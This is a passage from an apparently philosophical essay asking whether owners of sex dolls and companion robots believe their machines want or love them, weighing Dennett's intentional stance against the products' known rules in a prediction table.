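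She is only a potential buyer, and one comment can't show what owners think. We don't know what share of doll and companion robot owners say that their machine wants something, or how many of them mean it literally. Sales figures don't measure this, because people can buy a doll for sex, for company or out of curiosity without believing that it wants anything.

A survey that only counted phrases like "she missed me" would overestimate how many owners mean them literally. Marchesi and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a smartphone "why are you so stupid?", and hardly anyone who says this expects the phone to be hurt. It would be better to ask owners whether the doll would mind being sold, or whether they have ever gone home early for its sake. An owner who leaves the radio on so that the doll won't be lonely seems to believe it can be lonely, or is at least keeping up a thorough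 pretence.

### Does seeing a goal help the owner?

Dennett would judge the owner's belief by how well it predicts the machine's behavior, so its causes alone are no reason to dismiss it. So we can compare the predictions of an owner who assumes that a doll loves them with those of an owner who has only read the manual and the terms of sale.

| Situation | Prediction from "it loves me" | Prediction from the known rules |
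|---|---|---|
| The owner tells a chatbot doll about a bad day | Sympathy | A reply of some kind |
| The owner tells Evas Doll's legs to move, after two minutes of silence and without the wake word | The usual movement, perhaps more eagerly | No movement |
| The owner of a WMDoll stops paying for conversation | It will remember the owner | It loses its memory |
| The owner of a Realbotix robot connects another language model | The same affection as before | Possibly a different manner and different refusals |

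Assuming that the doll loves its owner works better only in the first row, because it helps predict little besides the doll's words. The owner could predict the sympathetic reply equally well by assuming only that the doll talks like someone who loves them, and that wouldn't lead them to expect anything else.

A companion robot could in principle be more like the humanoid with the cup, whose behaviour a goal does predict better than rules.

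UBTech says a "proactive care engine" lets the U1 respond to its surroundings without a wake word. It doesn't describe anything as specific as a U1 that finds its owner crying, tries asking a question, then playing music, then calling a friend, and stops once the owner feels better. If a U1 did behave that way, an observer could predict its behaviour better by assuming it had a goal than by using a list of rules.

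Owners may also rarely find out that they are wrong. Someone who thinks a doll is lonely will talk to it every evening, and it will answer each time as if it had been waiting. The owner would have to leave the doll alone and record what it did to learn that it hadn't been waiting, and a person who believed it was lonely would be the least willing to do that.
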